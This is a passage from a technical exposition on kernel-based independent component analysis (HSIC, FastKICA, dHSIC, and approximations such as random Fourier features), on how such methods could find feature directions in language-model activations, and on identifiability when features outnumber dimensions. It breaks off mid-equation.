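To find directions with such a measure, we whiten the activations, as in ordinary ICA, and look for the rotation that makes the read-outs least dependent. For the fair coins, HSIC is 0.037 at a rotation of 45°, 0.030 at 30°, 0.012 at 15° and 0 at 0°, so an algorithm that starts at 30° and keeps reducing HSIC recovers the coins. Unlike FastICA, HSIC compares the read-outs with each other, so it requires no assumptions about the shape of their distributions.

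Bach and Jordan proposed the first algorithms of this type three years before HSIC appeared. In place of a sum of squared covariances, they use the largest *correlation* between f(u) and g(v) over all functions in the kernel's family. On a finite sample this is useless as it stands. A function can single out one input and be nearly flat on the rest, and if f and g both single out the same input, their correlation is 1 whatever the data. Bach and Jordan therefore add a penalty to the variance in the denominator:

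cov(f(u), g(v)) / √[(var f(u) + κ‖f‖²)(var g(v) + κ‖g‖²)],

where ‖f‖ is the length of f and κ is a small constant. Functions that pick out single inputs are long, so the penalty rules them out.

With more than two read-outs, the same idea leads to an eigenvalue problem whose size grows with the number of read-outs. The algorithm has two versions: KCCA, which uses only the smallest eigenvalue, and KGV, which uses the product of all of them. With two read-outs and a Gaussian kernel, the KGV objective approaches a limit as the kernel narrows, and near independence this limit agrees with mutual information up to second order. Both versions search over rotations by steepest descent.

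Bach and Jordan mixed artificial sources from 18 distributions, including heavy-tailed, flat, lopsided and many-peaked ones. They compared their algorithms with three others at default settings: FastICA, JADE (which uses fourth-order statistics related to kurtosis), and a version of InfoMax that handles both heavy-tailed and flat sources. The table shows the average error, multiplied by 100, where 0 means the algorithm recovered the sources perfectly.

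| Sources | Samples | FastICA | JADE | InfoMax | KCCA | KGV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 8 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| 8 | 4,000 | 18 | 16 | 41 | 16 | 8 |
| 16 | 4,000 | 42 | 38 | 130 | 31 | 19 |

On average, KGV roughly halves FastICA's error in every row, but the gain varies widely between distributions. With two sources and 1,000 samples, the biggest gain was on an asymmetric mixture of four Gaussians with an excess kurtosis of only −0.29, where the error fell from 22.9 to 3.9. The error fell from 5.8 to 2.9 for the heavy-tailed double exponential, but only from 6.4 to 5.7 for a Student distribution with five degrees of freedom. Features that are usually inactive tend to have heavy tails, so the gain over FastICA may be modest for them. The default FastICA was also a fairly weak baseline, because it used a polynomial where its inventors recommend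 slower-growing functions.

The test with outliers was fairer in this respect. Bach and Jordan added +5 or −5 to one component of up to 25 samples, and both kernel algorithms were significantly more robust than FastICA, including the versions with the recommended functions. This is probably because a Gaussian kernel never exceeds 1, which limits the effect of an extreme sample, whereas a fourth power can grow without limit. Sela and Kimmel (2016), in *Randomized Independent Component Analysis*, repeated the experiment 1,000 times and also found kernel ICA the most robust. Their approximation of it, which takes less computation, came second.

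### FastKICA and local minima

Shen and colleagues' algorithm, FastKICA, searches for directions by minimizing the sum of HSIC over all pairs of read-outs. With d read-outs there are d(d − 1)/2 pairs, which is also the number of angles that define a rotation. Ordinary gradient descent uses only the slope of the objective, while FastKICA also uses its curvature to set how far to move. Computing the full curvature would take a lot of computation, but at the correct solution it reduces to one value per angle. FastKICA uses this simpler form everywhere, dividing each angle's slope by its curvature to get a step. The approximation is poor far from the solution but becomes exact as the algorithm reaches it.

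On 24 artificial data sets with eight sources and 40,000 samples each, FastKICA's average error was 0.40 on the scale above, compared with 0.83 for JADE. FastKICA took 91 seconds, including a run of JADE to supply the starting point, while JADE alone took less than half a second. Gradient descent on the same objective was about as accurate as FastKICA but took 618 seconds. Shen and colleagues used FastICA only to supply starting points in another experiment, so their results do not show how much more accurate FastKICA is than FastICA. In their outlier test, FastKICA clearly beat four other methods that make few assumptions about the sources, but FastICA was not one of them.

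A search by rotation can stop at a *local minimum*, a rotation that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall. From random starting points, again with eight sources, FastKICA reached the correct solution 37% of the time, while gradient descent produced nothing useful. Failures are easy to recognize because the correct solution has a clearly lower HSIC than the others. If starts succeed independently at that rate, ten starts all fail about 1% of the time.

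Restarts would probably not work as well for activations, because the number of angles grows from 28 for eight read-outs to almost half a million for 1,000. Neither Bach and Jordan nor Shen and colleagues tested more than 16 sources. With 16, Bach and Jordan could no longer reliably find the best solution with a few restarts, so for the last row of their table they started from the solutions of the other three algorithms. For a large network, kernel ICA is therefore more plausible for refining a FastICA solution than for replacing FastICA.

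### Choosing the kernel width

In theory, HSIC with a Gaussian kernel of any width is zero only under independence, but the width matters a great deal on a finite sample. A wide kernel smooths the objective and removes local minima, but can shift the best rotation away from the true one. A narrow kernel picks up finer detail but creates more local minima. If the kernel is so narrow that no two samples count as similar, K is the identity matrix and contains no information about the data. Bach and Jordan used a width of 1 for up to 1,000 samples and 0.5 for more, with read-outs of variance 1. Shen and colleagues suggest starting a search from a random point at width 1, then reducing the width to 0.5.

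Shen and colleagues tested where FastKICA breaks down by using sources that were Gaussian apart from a fine ripple in their density. With a kernel width of 0.5, its results worsened as the ripple became finer, until they were no better than chance. Two much slower methods, which adapt to the scale of the data, still separated the sources. A narrower kernel would have failed only at a finer ripple, but it would have created more local minima. The researchers note that real mixtures are not typically like this, but the experiment shows that HSIC can be near zero on a finite sample because the kernel is too wide to detect the dependence.

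### Independence in pairs and in larger groups

FastKICA compares read-outs only two at a time. By Comon's theorem, this is enough for a mixture of independent sources, although Shen and colleagues caution that a joint criterion might perform differently on a finite sample. Without that assumption, a group can be dependent even when every pair in it is independent. For example, if s₁ and s₂ are independent fair coin flips with values ±1, their product s₃ = s₁s₂ is +1 when the flips agree and −1 when they differ. Knowing one of the three values doesn't help predict either of the others, but any two determine the third. The sum of pairwise HSIC is zero, so FastKICA's objective cannot detect the dependence.

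Pfister and colleagues, in *Kernel-based Tests for Joint Independence* (2016), extended HSIC to cover this case. Their measure, dHSIC, multiplies one kernel for each of the d read-outs:

dHSIC = E[∏ⱼ kⱼ(uⱼ, uⱼ′)] + ∏ⱼ E[kⱼ(uⱼ, uⱼ′)] − 2E[∏ⱼ k̄ⱼ(uⱼ)].

For two read-outs, dHSIC is ordinary HSIC. For the three coins, with Gaussian kernels of width 1, dHSIC is 0.081. *Differentially Private Joint Independence Test* (2025) equivalently describes dHSIC as the square of a gap between two averages of the same function, one over the real samples and one over samples pieced together from different inputs. The function is the one of length at most 1 that makes this gap largest. Pfister and colleagues provide three ways to decide whether a value is too large to be chance: a permutation test, a bootstrap, and a faster approximation based on a gamma distribution.

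When there are many read-outs, the product of their kernels becomes tiny. For a fair coin, the average kernel value at width 1 is 0.57, and the product of 1,000 such values is about 10⁻²⁴⁶. Much wider kernels would prevent this but would miss fine detail. For activations, dHSIC therefore makes most sense as a test on small groups of read-outs that already look related.

### When the features themselves are dependent

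If the true features are dependent, minimizing HSIC can select other directions, as minimizing mutual information did for the loaded coins. For the same coins, among uncorrelated pairs with variance 1, HSIC at width 1 is lowest for the mixtures y₁ and y₂, at 0.022, so FastKICA would return the mixtures. HSIC rises as the pair rotates away from them and reaches 0.040 at the pair with the largest total kurtosis, which is much closer to the true coins.

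Allowing correlated read-outs helps only at some kernel widths. At width 1, the loaded coins have an HSIC of 0.047, more than twice that of the mixtures. At width 0.5 the order reverses, with 0.062 for the coins and 0.072 for the mixtures, which agrees with the ranking by mutual information. So when no pair is independent, changing the kernel width alone can change which pair appears least dependent.

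In such a case, a kernel search at least provides a warning. The lowest HSIC for any uncorrelated pair here is 0.022, and with enough samples a permutation test would show that this is not zero. Shen and colleagues point out that the quantity FastKICA minimizes is also the statistic of an independence test, so it can show that the read-outs the search found are still dependent.

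## Can dependence be measured cheaply enough for activation data?

Shen and colleagues ran FastKICA on at most 16 read-outs and 40,000 samples. Each activation vector in the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model, has 768 entries, and a researcher can easily record a million such vectors. For a million vectors, the full similarity table for one direction has 10¹² entries, or 4 terabytes at four bytes each. Each of the 768 × 767/2 = 294,528 pairs of directions takes 10¹² multiplications, so evaluating FastKICA's objective once takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ multiplications. A search has to repeat this many times because each rotation changes the read-outs.

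Approximations can reduce this computation a thousandfold or more, but they do not reduce the amount of text needed to see how two rare features are related. For many features, the amount of text is probably the harder limit.

### Replacing the table with short lists

Most approximations replace each value u of a read-out with a list of M numbers, z(u), chosen so that the dot product of z(u) and z(u′) is close to the kernel value k(u, u′). If the lists for all n inputs form the rows of a matrix Zᵤ, then the table K is roughly ZᵤZᵤᵀ. With a matrix Zᵥ for the second read-out, HSIC becomes

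HSIC(u, v) ≈ ‖(1/n) ZᵤᵀHZᵥ‖².

Like the definition of HSIC, this is a sum of squared covariances, but between the M entries of each list instead of infinitely many functions. The matrix inside the norm is M × M, and computing it takes about nM² multiplications instead of n². For a million samples and lists of 20 numbers, that is 4 × 10⁸ multiplications instead of 10¹².

Bach and Jordan build the lists by *incomplete Cholesky decomposition*, as do Shen and colleagues. At each step, the algorithm picks the recorded input that the current lists represent worst and uses the similarities to that input to add one number to every list. It stops when the total remaining error falls below a threshold. It computes only the table's diagonal (which is all ones for a Gaussian kernel) and the columns for the chosen inputs. *Brisk Kernel ICA*, a 2007 book chapter, finds that this method works better than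 computing a random subset of the table's entries.

How long the lists must be depends on the tails of the read-out. Bach and Jordan show that, for a fixed error, the list length M needs to grow only like log n in the number of samples n if the tails fall off as fast as a Gaussian's, but roughly like n^(1/d) if the density falls off like 1/|x|^d. Going from 1,000 samples to a million doubles log n but, for d = 4, multiplies n^(1/d) by 5.6. A sample far out in the tail resembles no other sample, so it needs its own entry in the lists. Bach and Jordan's algorithms avoid this growth because their penalty term makes small errors harmless, but plain HSIC has no such term. Features that are usually inactive have heavy tails, so under plain HSIC their read-outs may need longer lists than those of random directions.

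The *Nyström method* picks the inputs at random, which is simpler but can miss rare values. If a feature is active on one token in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 inputs from a million has a 37% chance of containing no active example. In that case, with a narrow kernel, the resulting lists still separate active inputs from inactive ones but do not distinguish between different active strengths.

Kalinke and Szabó (2023), in *Nyström M-Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion*, prove that about √n inputs can be enough for the error to shrink as fast as that of the full calculation. Their estimator approximates the averages that make up HSIC, and its computing time grows as about n^1.5. Choosing M = √n in the nM² formula above would save no time over the full calculation. The estimator can also measure joint dependence among several read-outs, as dHSIC does. In a test with four variables and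 1,500 samples, it matched the full calculation's results in half the time, though it did worse on smaller samples.

### Random Fourier features

Another way to build the lists uses no recorded inputs at all. The Gaussian kernel of width λ is an average of cosine waves,

k(a, b) = E[cos(ω(a − b))],

where the frequency ω has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/λ. Since cos(ω(a − b)) = cos ωa cos ωb + sin ωa sin ωb, one can draw m random frequencies and record a cosine and a sine for each:

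z(u) = (cos ω₁u, sin ω₁u, …, cos ω_m u, sin ω_m u)/√m.

The dot products of these lists equal the kernel on average, and their 2m entries are called *random Fourier features*. (These "features" are just functions of a read-out, not features of the network.)

The mixed coins show how large the random error can be. For frequencies ω and ν, the covariance of cos ωy₁ and cos νy₂ is −¼(1 − cos √2ω)(1 − cos √2ν), and every covariance that involves a sine is zero. Averaging the squared covariance over all frequencies gives 0.037, the same HSIC as before. But the squared covariance is 0.032 when both frequencies are 1, and 0.906 when both are 2. The standard deviation of the estimate is 68% of the true value with 20 random features per read-out, 21% with 200, and 7% with 2,000.

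A poor draw of frequencies can hide dependence but cannot create it, because if two read-outs are independent, the covariances are zero at every frequency. A search can also draw new frequencies at every step, so that the errors tend to average out.

Sela and Kimmel used random Fourier features to speed up Bach and Jordan's two algorithms. When separating two mixed audio signals, KGV took 24 seconds instead of 258, while its error (on the same scale as before) rose from 1.2 to 1.3. KCCA took 28 seconds instead of 338, and its error rose from 3.2 to 3.3. With 1,000 samples from each of 18 artificial distributions, KGV's average error rose from 3.0 to 3.2, while FastICA's was 5.8. The error rose more for some distributions, in one case from 2.1 to 3.0. These results are encouraging, but all of them are for two sources.

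*Large-Scale Kernel Methods for Independence Testing* (Zhang, Filippi and colleagues, 2016) compared approximations to kernel independence tests on up to ten million samples. In the data, a number Y depended on whether certain pairs of entries in a vector X had the same sign, so Y was independent of each entry alone. X had 50 or 100 entries. With 100 entries and 500,000 samples, a test using 200 random Fourier features detected the dependence in all 100 trials, while the Nyström method with 200 inputs missed it 80% of the time. This ranking may not hold for pairs of read-outs, because a kernel on single numbers is much easier to approximate than one on vectors with 100 entries.

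### Blocks and sorting

One can also split the samples into blocks of size B, compute HSIC exactly within each block and average the results, which takes about nB operations. Zhang and colleagues found this less sensitive than the other two methods, which follows from their formulas. When the read-outs are independent, the noise in the full estimate shrinks as 1/n, but the noise in the block average shrinks only as 1/√(nB). With a million samples and blocks of 1,000, the block average is about 30 times as noisy. Each block also needs an unbiased version of HSIC, because the standard estimate is biased upward by an amount that depends on the block size, and averaging does not remove this bias. The same applies to a search that processes activations in small batches, as most neural network training does.

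Sorting gives the exact distance covariance between two read-outs without any large table. The hard part is the sum of |uᵢ − uⱼ||vᵢ − vⱼ| over all pairs of inputs. If we sort the inputs by u, the first factor is uᵢ − uⱼ whenever j comes before i. The second is vᵢ − vⱼ if vᵢ is larger and vⱼ − vᵢ otherwise. After multiplying out, we can compute input i's share of the sum from uᵢ, vᵢ and a few totals. These are the number of inputs and the sums of u, v and uv, taken both over all earlier inputs and over only those with a smaller v. A sorting algorithm can keep track of these totals as it runs, so the calculation takes on the order of n log₂ n steps for n inputs. This method works only when each read-out is a single number, because vectors have no natural order.

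The table gives rough operation counts for one pair of read-outs and a million samples.

| Method | Operations | Additional error |
|---|---|---|
| Full tables | 10¹² | None |
| Incomplete Cholesky, 20 inputs | 4 × 10⁸ | Poor representation of isolated values |
| Nyström (Kalinke and Szabó), 1,000 inputs | 4 × 10⁹ | Rare values may be missing |
| 20 random Fourier features | 4 × 10⁸ | Random choice of frequencies |
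| Blocks of 1,000 | 10⁹ | About 30 times the noise |
| Sorting, for distance covariance | 2 × 10⁷ | None |

Sorting has the lowest count, but graphics processors are much better at multiplying matrices than at sorting, so the real advantage of sorting over random Fourier features is smaller than the table shows.

### A search over 768 directions

With 20 random Fourier features for each of 768 read-outs, every activation becomes a list of 15,360 numbers. The covariance matrix of these lists fits into a gigabyte, and each 20 × 20 block of it gives the HSIC of one pair of read-outs. Computing the matrix for a million activations takes about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations, counting both multiplications and additions. A processor that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second would need five seconds, compared with about 100 minutes for the full tables.

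A search also needs the slope of the objective for each possible rotation. The number of operations in Shen and colleagues' method grows with the cube of the number of directions, reaching about 2 × 10¹⁷ per step here. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute slopes when training neural networks, avoids this cubic growth and takes only a few times as much computation as evaluating the objective. If a step takes 20 seconds, 1,000 steps take less than six hours. For activations with 4,096 entries, the same search would take 28 times as long, or about a week. The computation required therefore doesn't rule out a kernel search on a language model, although the search could still end in a local minimum.

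### Rare features need a lot of text

Suppose two independent features are each active on one token in 1,000. On average, they will be active together on one token in a million. A sample of a million tokens has a 37% chance of containing no overlap, so a lack of overlap is weak evidence that the features exclude each other. For a single pair, a lack of overlap becomes significant at the 5% level after about three million tokens. If we test all 294,528 pairs and correct for the number of tests, we need about 16 million.

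Features that tend to occur together are much easier to spot. If two features fire together ten times in a million tokens, the probability of this happening by chance is about one in nine million, low enough to stand out even among all those pairs.

The size of HSIC reflects the same asymmetry. For on/off features, normalized HSIC is the squared correlation, which was 0.22 for French text and French names. If two features each fire on 1% of tokens and never fire together, their covariance is −0.0001 and each has variance 0.0099, so their normalized HSIC is about 0.0001. This is the strongest negative relationship two such features can have. A low HSIC is therefore weak evidence that rare features are independent, and minimizing the sum of HSIC over all pairs barely penalizes directions that exclude each other.

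Noise can also hide such a small value. For independent on/off features, the standard estimate of normalized HSIC averages about 1/n over n tokens, so with 10,000 tokens this average is as large as the value we want to detect. In a single batch of 1,000 tokens, the unbiased estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.0014, which is 14 times that value. Averaging 1,000 such batches reduces the standard deviation to nearly half the value.

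Rare features also make it harder to choose a kernel width. If a read-out has variance 1 and represents an on/off feature that fires with probability p, it jumps by 1/√(p(1 − p)) when the feature turns on. That is about 10 for p = 1% and 32 for p = 0.1%. A Gaussian kernel of width 1 correctly treats active and inactive tokens as completely different. But if the feature has graded strengths, the kernel also treats read-outs of 25 and 35 as completely different, so a few hundred active tokens give little information about how the strengths of two features are related. A width of 10 would allow that comparison but blur the differences among weak activations.

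Zhang and colleagues, as well as Kalinke and Szabó, set the kernel width with a common rule based on the median distance between samples. This rule works badly for features that rarely fire. If a feature fires on one token in 1,000, then in 99.8% of pairs neither token activates it, so the median reflects only the background noise around zero. Distance covariance has no width to set, so it is a reasonable first choice for rare features.

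### Neighboring tokens are not separate samples

The sample sizes above assume that tokens are independent samples. In real text, a feature such as "this is in French" may stay active for hundreds of tokens in a row. If a million tokens come from 2,000 passages of 500 tokens each, they provide only 2,000 independent samples of a feature that is constant within each passage.

This invalidates the usual permutation test, which shuffles the values of one read-out among the tokens. For two independent features that are constant within passages, the squared correlation averages about 1/2,000, but shuffling individual tokens breaks up the passages and lowers the average to 1/1,000,000. The original value is therefore usually far larger than the shuffled ones, and the test will wrongly declare most such pairs dependent. The methods that Zhang and colleagues propose also assume independent samples,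 although their paper cites theoretical work that covers some kinds of dependent samples.

A simple remedy is to shuffle whole passages, pairing one read-out's values from each passage with the other's values from a different passage of the same length. This keeps the runs of active tokens intact. Another is to use only one token per passage, but this discards most of the data, which is a serious loss for rare features. Correlated tokens are less of a problem for a search for directions than for a test, because they mainly add noise to HSIC. The search then needs more text, and each batch should draw its tokens from many documents.

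### Direct searches on language models

No published study appears to search for directions in a language model's activations by minimizing HSIC, although one may exist under another name. Shen and colleagues minimized HSIC over directions, but only for small sets of artificial signals. Liu and Han fitted ICA to language-model activations, but they judged the directions by excess kurtosis rather than by the dependence between read-outs.

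Others have applied HSIC to language models for different purposes. *HIDE and Seek* (2025) uses it with a Gaussian kernel on a model's internal representations to detect hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. Shkabrii and colleagues use it to make models forget memorized text.

The closest measurements come from other kinds of network. *Rectified LpJEPA* (2026) presents a training method that encourages sparse representations. It measures normalized HSIC between pairs of coordinates, because total correlation is too hard to estimate in high dimensions. The values were consistently lower than for two methods that control only variances and correlations. This makes it plausible that sparse representations can also have low dependence, but the method did not minimize HSIC, and the coordinates were learned during training rather than found by analyzing a trained network.

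*A Stable Neural Statistical Dependence Estimator for Autoencoder Feature Analysis* (Hu and Príncipe, 2026) replaces fixed kernels with two small neural networks that learn which functions reveal the dependence between two variables. Hu and Príncipe tested this on a toy dataset and on images of handwritten digits, and included HSIC and kernel ICA only for reference. Training two networks for each of 294,528 pairs would take far more computation than random Fourier features.

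A first experiment on a language model could start from a FastICA solution and refine it by minimizing HSIC, estimated with random Fourier features. It could then use new text to measure the remaining dependence, with tests that shuffle whole passages. Comparing the directions before and after refinement would show whether reducing dependence directly makes them easier to interpret.

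## What happens to independence when there are more features than dimensions?

Refining directions with HSIC makes most sense if there are d independent read-outs to find, where d is the number of entries in an activation. When a network stores more than d features, each with its own direction, no such set of read-outs exists. This is true even if the features are perfectly independent, so the problem isn't caused by features occurring together, as French text and French names do. The activations may still contain enough information to find the feature directions, but a method that looks for a full set of independent coordinates will not find them all.

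### Why d independent read-outs cannot exist

Suppose n features have independent, non-Gaussian strengths s₁, …, sₙ and directions w₁, …, wₙ. Projecting the activation onto two vectors a and b gives the read-outs

u = (a·w₁)s₁ + … + (a·wₙ)sₙ and v = (b·w₁)s₁ + … + (b·wₙ)sₙ.

Both u and v are weighted sums of the same independent quantities, so the Darmois–Skitovich theorem applies. If u and v are independent, no feature can contribute to both, so every wᵢ is perpendicular to a or to b.

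Suppose there are d independent read-outs, with linearly independent vectors a₁, …, a_d. Each feature contributes to at most one read-out. It also contributes to at least one, because in d dimensions only the zero vector is perpendicular to d linearly independent vectors. So every feature direction is perpendicular to all but one of a₁, …, a_d. The directions perpendicular to any given d − 1 of these vectors lie on a single line, and there are d ways to choose the vector left out. The features can therefore have at most d distinct directions, counting opposite directions as one.

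For most arrangements of features, no pair of read-outs is independent once there are enough features. If every set of d feature directions is linearly independent, which is almost certain for random directions, then a can be perpendicular to at most d − 1 of the features, and so can b. At most 2(d − 1) features can therefore be perpendicular to a or b, and if there are more, the two read-outs are dependent. In 1,000 dimensions, 1,999 features with random directions are enough to make every pair of read-outs dependent.

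Groups of features can still be independent of one another if they occupy separate subspaces. Suppose an activation has four entries, three features use only the first two, and three others use only the last two. No four read-outs are independent, but the first pair of entries is independent of the last pair because no feature contributes to both. Theis (2004), in *Uniqueness of complex and multidimensional independent component analysis*, used a version of the Darmois–Skitovich theorem for vectors to show that a division into independent groups can be unique. *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility* sketches a proof for groups that cannot be split any further. Without that condition, merging any two groups would give another valid division. Random directions do not fall into separate subspaces, and whether the features of real models do has to be measured.

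### Three features in a plane

In two dimensions, we can see exactly what happens to a search for a rotation. Take three independent features with the same distribution and variance 1, and point their directions at 0°, 120° and 240°. The activations then have variance 1.5 in every direction, so whitening only rescales them. The read-out at angle θ is

u = s₁cos θ + s₂cos(θ − 120°) + s₃cos(θ − 240°).

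The read-out's kurtosis follows from the rule used for the coins, in which each source counts with the fourth power of its weight. When the read-out's variance is not 1, *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) applies the rule to the fourth cumulant, which is the excess kurtosis times the variance squared. At every angle, the squares of the three cosines add up to 3/2 and their fourth powers add up to 9/8. The read-out's excess kurtosis is therefore always (9/8)/(3/2)² = 1/2 of a single feature's.

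Skewness, the average of the third power of a read-out with mean 0 and variance 1, does depend on the angle. It is zero for symmetric distributions and positive for a feature that is usually off and sometimes takes a positive value. The cubes of the three cosines add up to ¾cos 3θ, so if each feature has skewness γ, the read-out has skewness

γ cos 3θ/√6.

The table gives both measures for on/off features that are active 5% of the time, which have an excess kurtosis of about 15 and a skewness of 4.1.

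| Angle | Read-out | Excess kurtosis | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | s₁ − ½s₂ − ½s₃ | 7.5 | 1.7 |
| 30° | (√3/2)(s₁ − s₃) | 7.5 | 0 |
| 60° | ½s₁ + ½s₂ − s₃ | 7.5 | −1.7 |
| 90° | (√3/2)(s₂ − s₃) | 7.5 | 0 |

An ICA algorithm that scores a perpendicular pair of read-outs by their total kurtosis gives every rotation the same score. The sum of their squared skewnesses is also the same at every rotation, γ²/6, because turning a read-out by 90° changes cos 3θ to sin 3θ. Other scores, such as log cosh or HSIC, can vary with the angle. But no two of these features are perpendicular, so a perpendicular pair of read-outs can line up with at most one of them.

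Searching for a *single* direction with the highest skewness works here, because the skewness has three peaks, at 0°, 120° and 240°, which are exactly the feature directions. The search also gets the signs right, because the skewness is negative in the opposite directions. However, it has to start afresh for each feature. If it is restricted to directions perpendicular to the last, as in one-at-a-time versions of FastICA, then after finding s₁ it can only return the mixture of s₂ and s₃ at 90°.

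This success depends on the arrangement. In the toy network that Elhage and colleagues trained, five equally important features formed a regular pentagon. For five equal, independent features arranged this way, the same calculation gives every read-out zero skewness and 0.3 times the excess kurtosis of a single feature. The lowest cumulant that depends on the read-out's angle θ is the fifth, which varies as cos 5θ. The usual measures can therefore fail to find features in a regular arrangement, even when the features are independent and strongly non-Gaussian.

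### Ten thousand features in 1,000 dimensions

Irregular arrangements in many dimensions are more favorable. Suppose 10,000 independent on/off features have random directions of length 1 in 1,000 dimensions, and each is active on one input in 1,000. About ten are then active at a time. With p = 0.001, each feature has an excess kurtosis of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 6 = 995. (For features that can fire with either sign, a formula from Forré gives 997, so the sign hardly matters.)

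If we project the activation onto a vector a of length 1, feature i contributes with weight cᵢ = a·wᵢ. The rule for fourth cumulants gives the read-out an excess kurtosis of

995 × (c₁⁴ + … + cₙ⁴)/(c₁² + … + cₙ²)².

For a random vector a in d = 1,000 dimensions, cᵢ² averages 1/d = 0.001, and cᵢ⁴ averages about 3/d² = 0.000003. Over 10,000 features, the squares add up to 10 and the fourth powers to 0.03. The excess kurtosis is therefore 995 × 0.03/10² ≈ 0.3.

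If a is one of the feature directions, that feature has weight 1 and the other 9,999 weights are distributed as before. The squared weights now add up to 11 and the fourth powers to 1.03, so the excess kurtosis is 995 × 1.03/121 = 8.5, 28 times as high as for a random direction. Skewness separates the two cases even better, since it is 0.87 along a feature direction and typically within about 0.01 of zero along a random one.

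Read-outs along feature directions are far less Gaussian than those along random directions, but dependence between pairs of read-outs separates the two kinds of direction much less well. For two independent read-outs u and v with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of u²v² is 1. Here it is about 1.10 both for two feature directions and for two random perpendicular directions, so by this measure the features look no more independent. The excess over 1 comes from inputs with unusually many active features, which tend to have larger read-outs in every direction.

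A search for one direction at a time can therefore succeed even where no independent basis exists. The read-outs it finds would also be useful for detecting whether a feature is active. Along a feature's own direction, the feature adds 1 when it is active and the other features add interference with a standard deviation of 0.1, so a threshold at 0.5 would almost always give the right answer.

An algorithm that keeps its directions perpendicular would recover only some of the features, and only approximately. Suppose it picked 1,000 of the 10,000 features at random and then made their directions perpendicular with FastICA's formula (CCᵀ)^(−1/2)C. By a standard result on random matrices, the adjusted directions would have an average cosine of about 0.85 with the originals, and the excess kurtosis would fall from 8.5 to about 5.4. These directions would still be recognizable as features, but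 the other 9,000 features would be missing.

Even a search for single directions is hard in practice, because excess kurtosis changes little near a random starting vector. Such a vector has a cosine of only about 0.12 with the closest of the 10,000 features. The excess kurtosis is 0.3 there, 0.9 at a cosine of 0.5, and 5.8 at a cosine of 0.9.

A small sample also creates false peaks. Suppose the vector a points at one recorded input with ten active features. The read-out for that input is about 30 standard deviations from the mean. In a sample of 100,000 inputs, this one value adds 30⁴/100,000 ≈ 8 to the excess kurtosis, nearly as much as a real feature does. With ten million inputs, it adds less than 0.1, and even the inputs with the most active features add less than 1. Checking each direction on new inputs would also expose false peaks.

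Heavier superposition makes feature directions harder to find. With 100,000 features instead of 10,000, the excess kurtosis is 0.13 along a feature and 0.03 along a random direction, and an active feature stands out from the interference by only about three standard deviations. The success of a search for non-Gaussian directions therefore depends heavily on how many features the network stores per dimension and on how their directions are arranged.

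### Identifiable but not separable

Finding a feature's direction and recovering its strength are different problems. *Contributions to Theory and Algorithms of Independent Component Analysis and Signal Separation* (Eriksson, 2004) defines the model x = Ws as *separable* if a linear map can recover the sources s, up to order and scale, and every linear map that produces as many independent outputs as there are sources recovers them in this way. The model is *identifiable* if every way of writing x as a mixture of independent sources, under the model's assumptions, uses the same directions.

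Eriksson and Visa Koivunen proved the conditions for both in a paper the same year. The model is separable only if at most one source is Gaussian and the directions are linearly independent, which rules out superposition. If no source is Gaussian, the model is identifiable as long as no two directions lie on the same line. In theory, then, activations with just two entries determine the directions of any number of non-Gaussian features, which Eriksson calls "rather striking".

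Forré gives a full proof of the underlying theorem. Suppose two mixtures, Ws and Vr, have the same distribution, and let ψᵢ and φⱼ be the logarithms of the characteristic functions of sᵢ and rⱼ. As in the proof of the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, independence gives a sum of logarithms for each mixture, so near t = 0

ψ₁(w₁·t) + … + ψₙ(wₙ·t) = φ₁(v₁·t) + … + φ_m(v_m·t).

Suppose v₁ is not parallel to any other direction in this equation. If we shift t by a vector perpendicular to w₁, the first term on the left stays the same, so subtracting the original equation from the shifted one removes that term. Repeating this for every direction except v₁ leaves only differences between shifted copies of φ₁. These must be zero for shifts of any size, which is possible only if φ₁ is a polynomial. In that case r₁ must be Gaussian or constant. So if r₁ is neither, its direction must also appear among w₁,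 …, wₙ.

The activation does not determine the strengths, however, because x = Ws then has more unknowns than equations. The directions of the three features at 120° add up to zero, so an input on which all three have strength 1 produces the same activation as one on which all three are off. No method can distinguish these two inputs using the activation alone, although a researcher who assumes that few features are active will guess that all three are off.

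Between these extremes, researchers can often recover the distribution of a feature's strength. Eriksson defines a model as *unique* if it determines both the directions and the distributions of the sources. Activations with ten entries can determine the distributions of up to 220 sources if the sources are non-Gaussian and have finite variance and characteristic functions that are never zero. Rare on/off features meet all three conditions. A researcher could then learn how often a feature is active without knowing for certain whether it is active on a particular input.

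Gaussian noise weakens these guarantees. When sources outnumber dimensions, even one Gaussian source can make the model unidentifiable. Wang and Seigal give an example with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If the third source is Gaussian, its direction could equally be (1, 2), because changing the distributions of the other two sources can compensate. The directions of the non-Gaussian sources remain identifiable. Wang and Seigal show that, for directions in general position, the whole model stays identifiable with one Gaussian source if there are at most d(d − 1)/2 sources in total, which is 499,500 for d = 1,000.

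Identifiability also assumes perfect knowledge of the distribution of x, which a finite sample may estimate poorly. *Identifiable but Hard to Estimate* (Xiao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies equally spaced directions in a plane, for sources with identical symmetric distributions, and assumes that the researcher knows everything except the overall rotation. With ten sources, neighboring lines are 18° apart. Estimating the rotation to within 4.5° with a probability of at least 75% takes at least 60 million observations, even though every read-out is non-Gaussian, with an excess kurtosis of 0.6. It takes so many because, for the distribution used in the paper, cumulants below the 20th order are the same at every rotation. The required sample size grows exponentially with the number of sources.

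Equal spacing is an unusually hard case. Xiao and colleagues note that with uneven spacing, even the covariances can be informative if the researcher knows the angles between the directions. With random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the fourth cumulant is enough to distinguish features from other directions. But a network could still contain small groups of features in regular arrangements, like Elhage and colleagues' pentagon, and the result is a serious concern for those groups.

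### Estimating more directions than dimensions

Overcomplete ICA tries to estimate all n directions even though n is greater than d. Podosinnikova, Perry and colleagues (2019), in *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP*, developed a version called OverICA that assumes nothing about sparsity. Its main ingredient is a covariance matrix in which each input x counts in proportion to exp(t·x), for some chosen vector t. This weight is a product of one factor per feature, so independent features stay independent after the weighting and only their variances change. The weighted covariance matrix is therefore

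C(t) = ω₁(t)w₁w₁ᵀ + … + ωₙ(t)wₙwₙᵀ,

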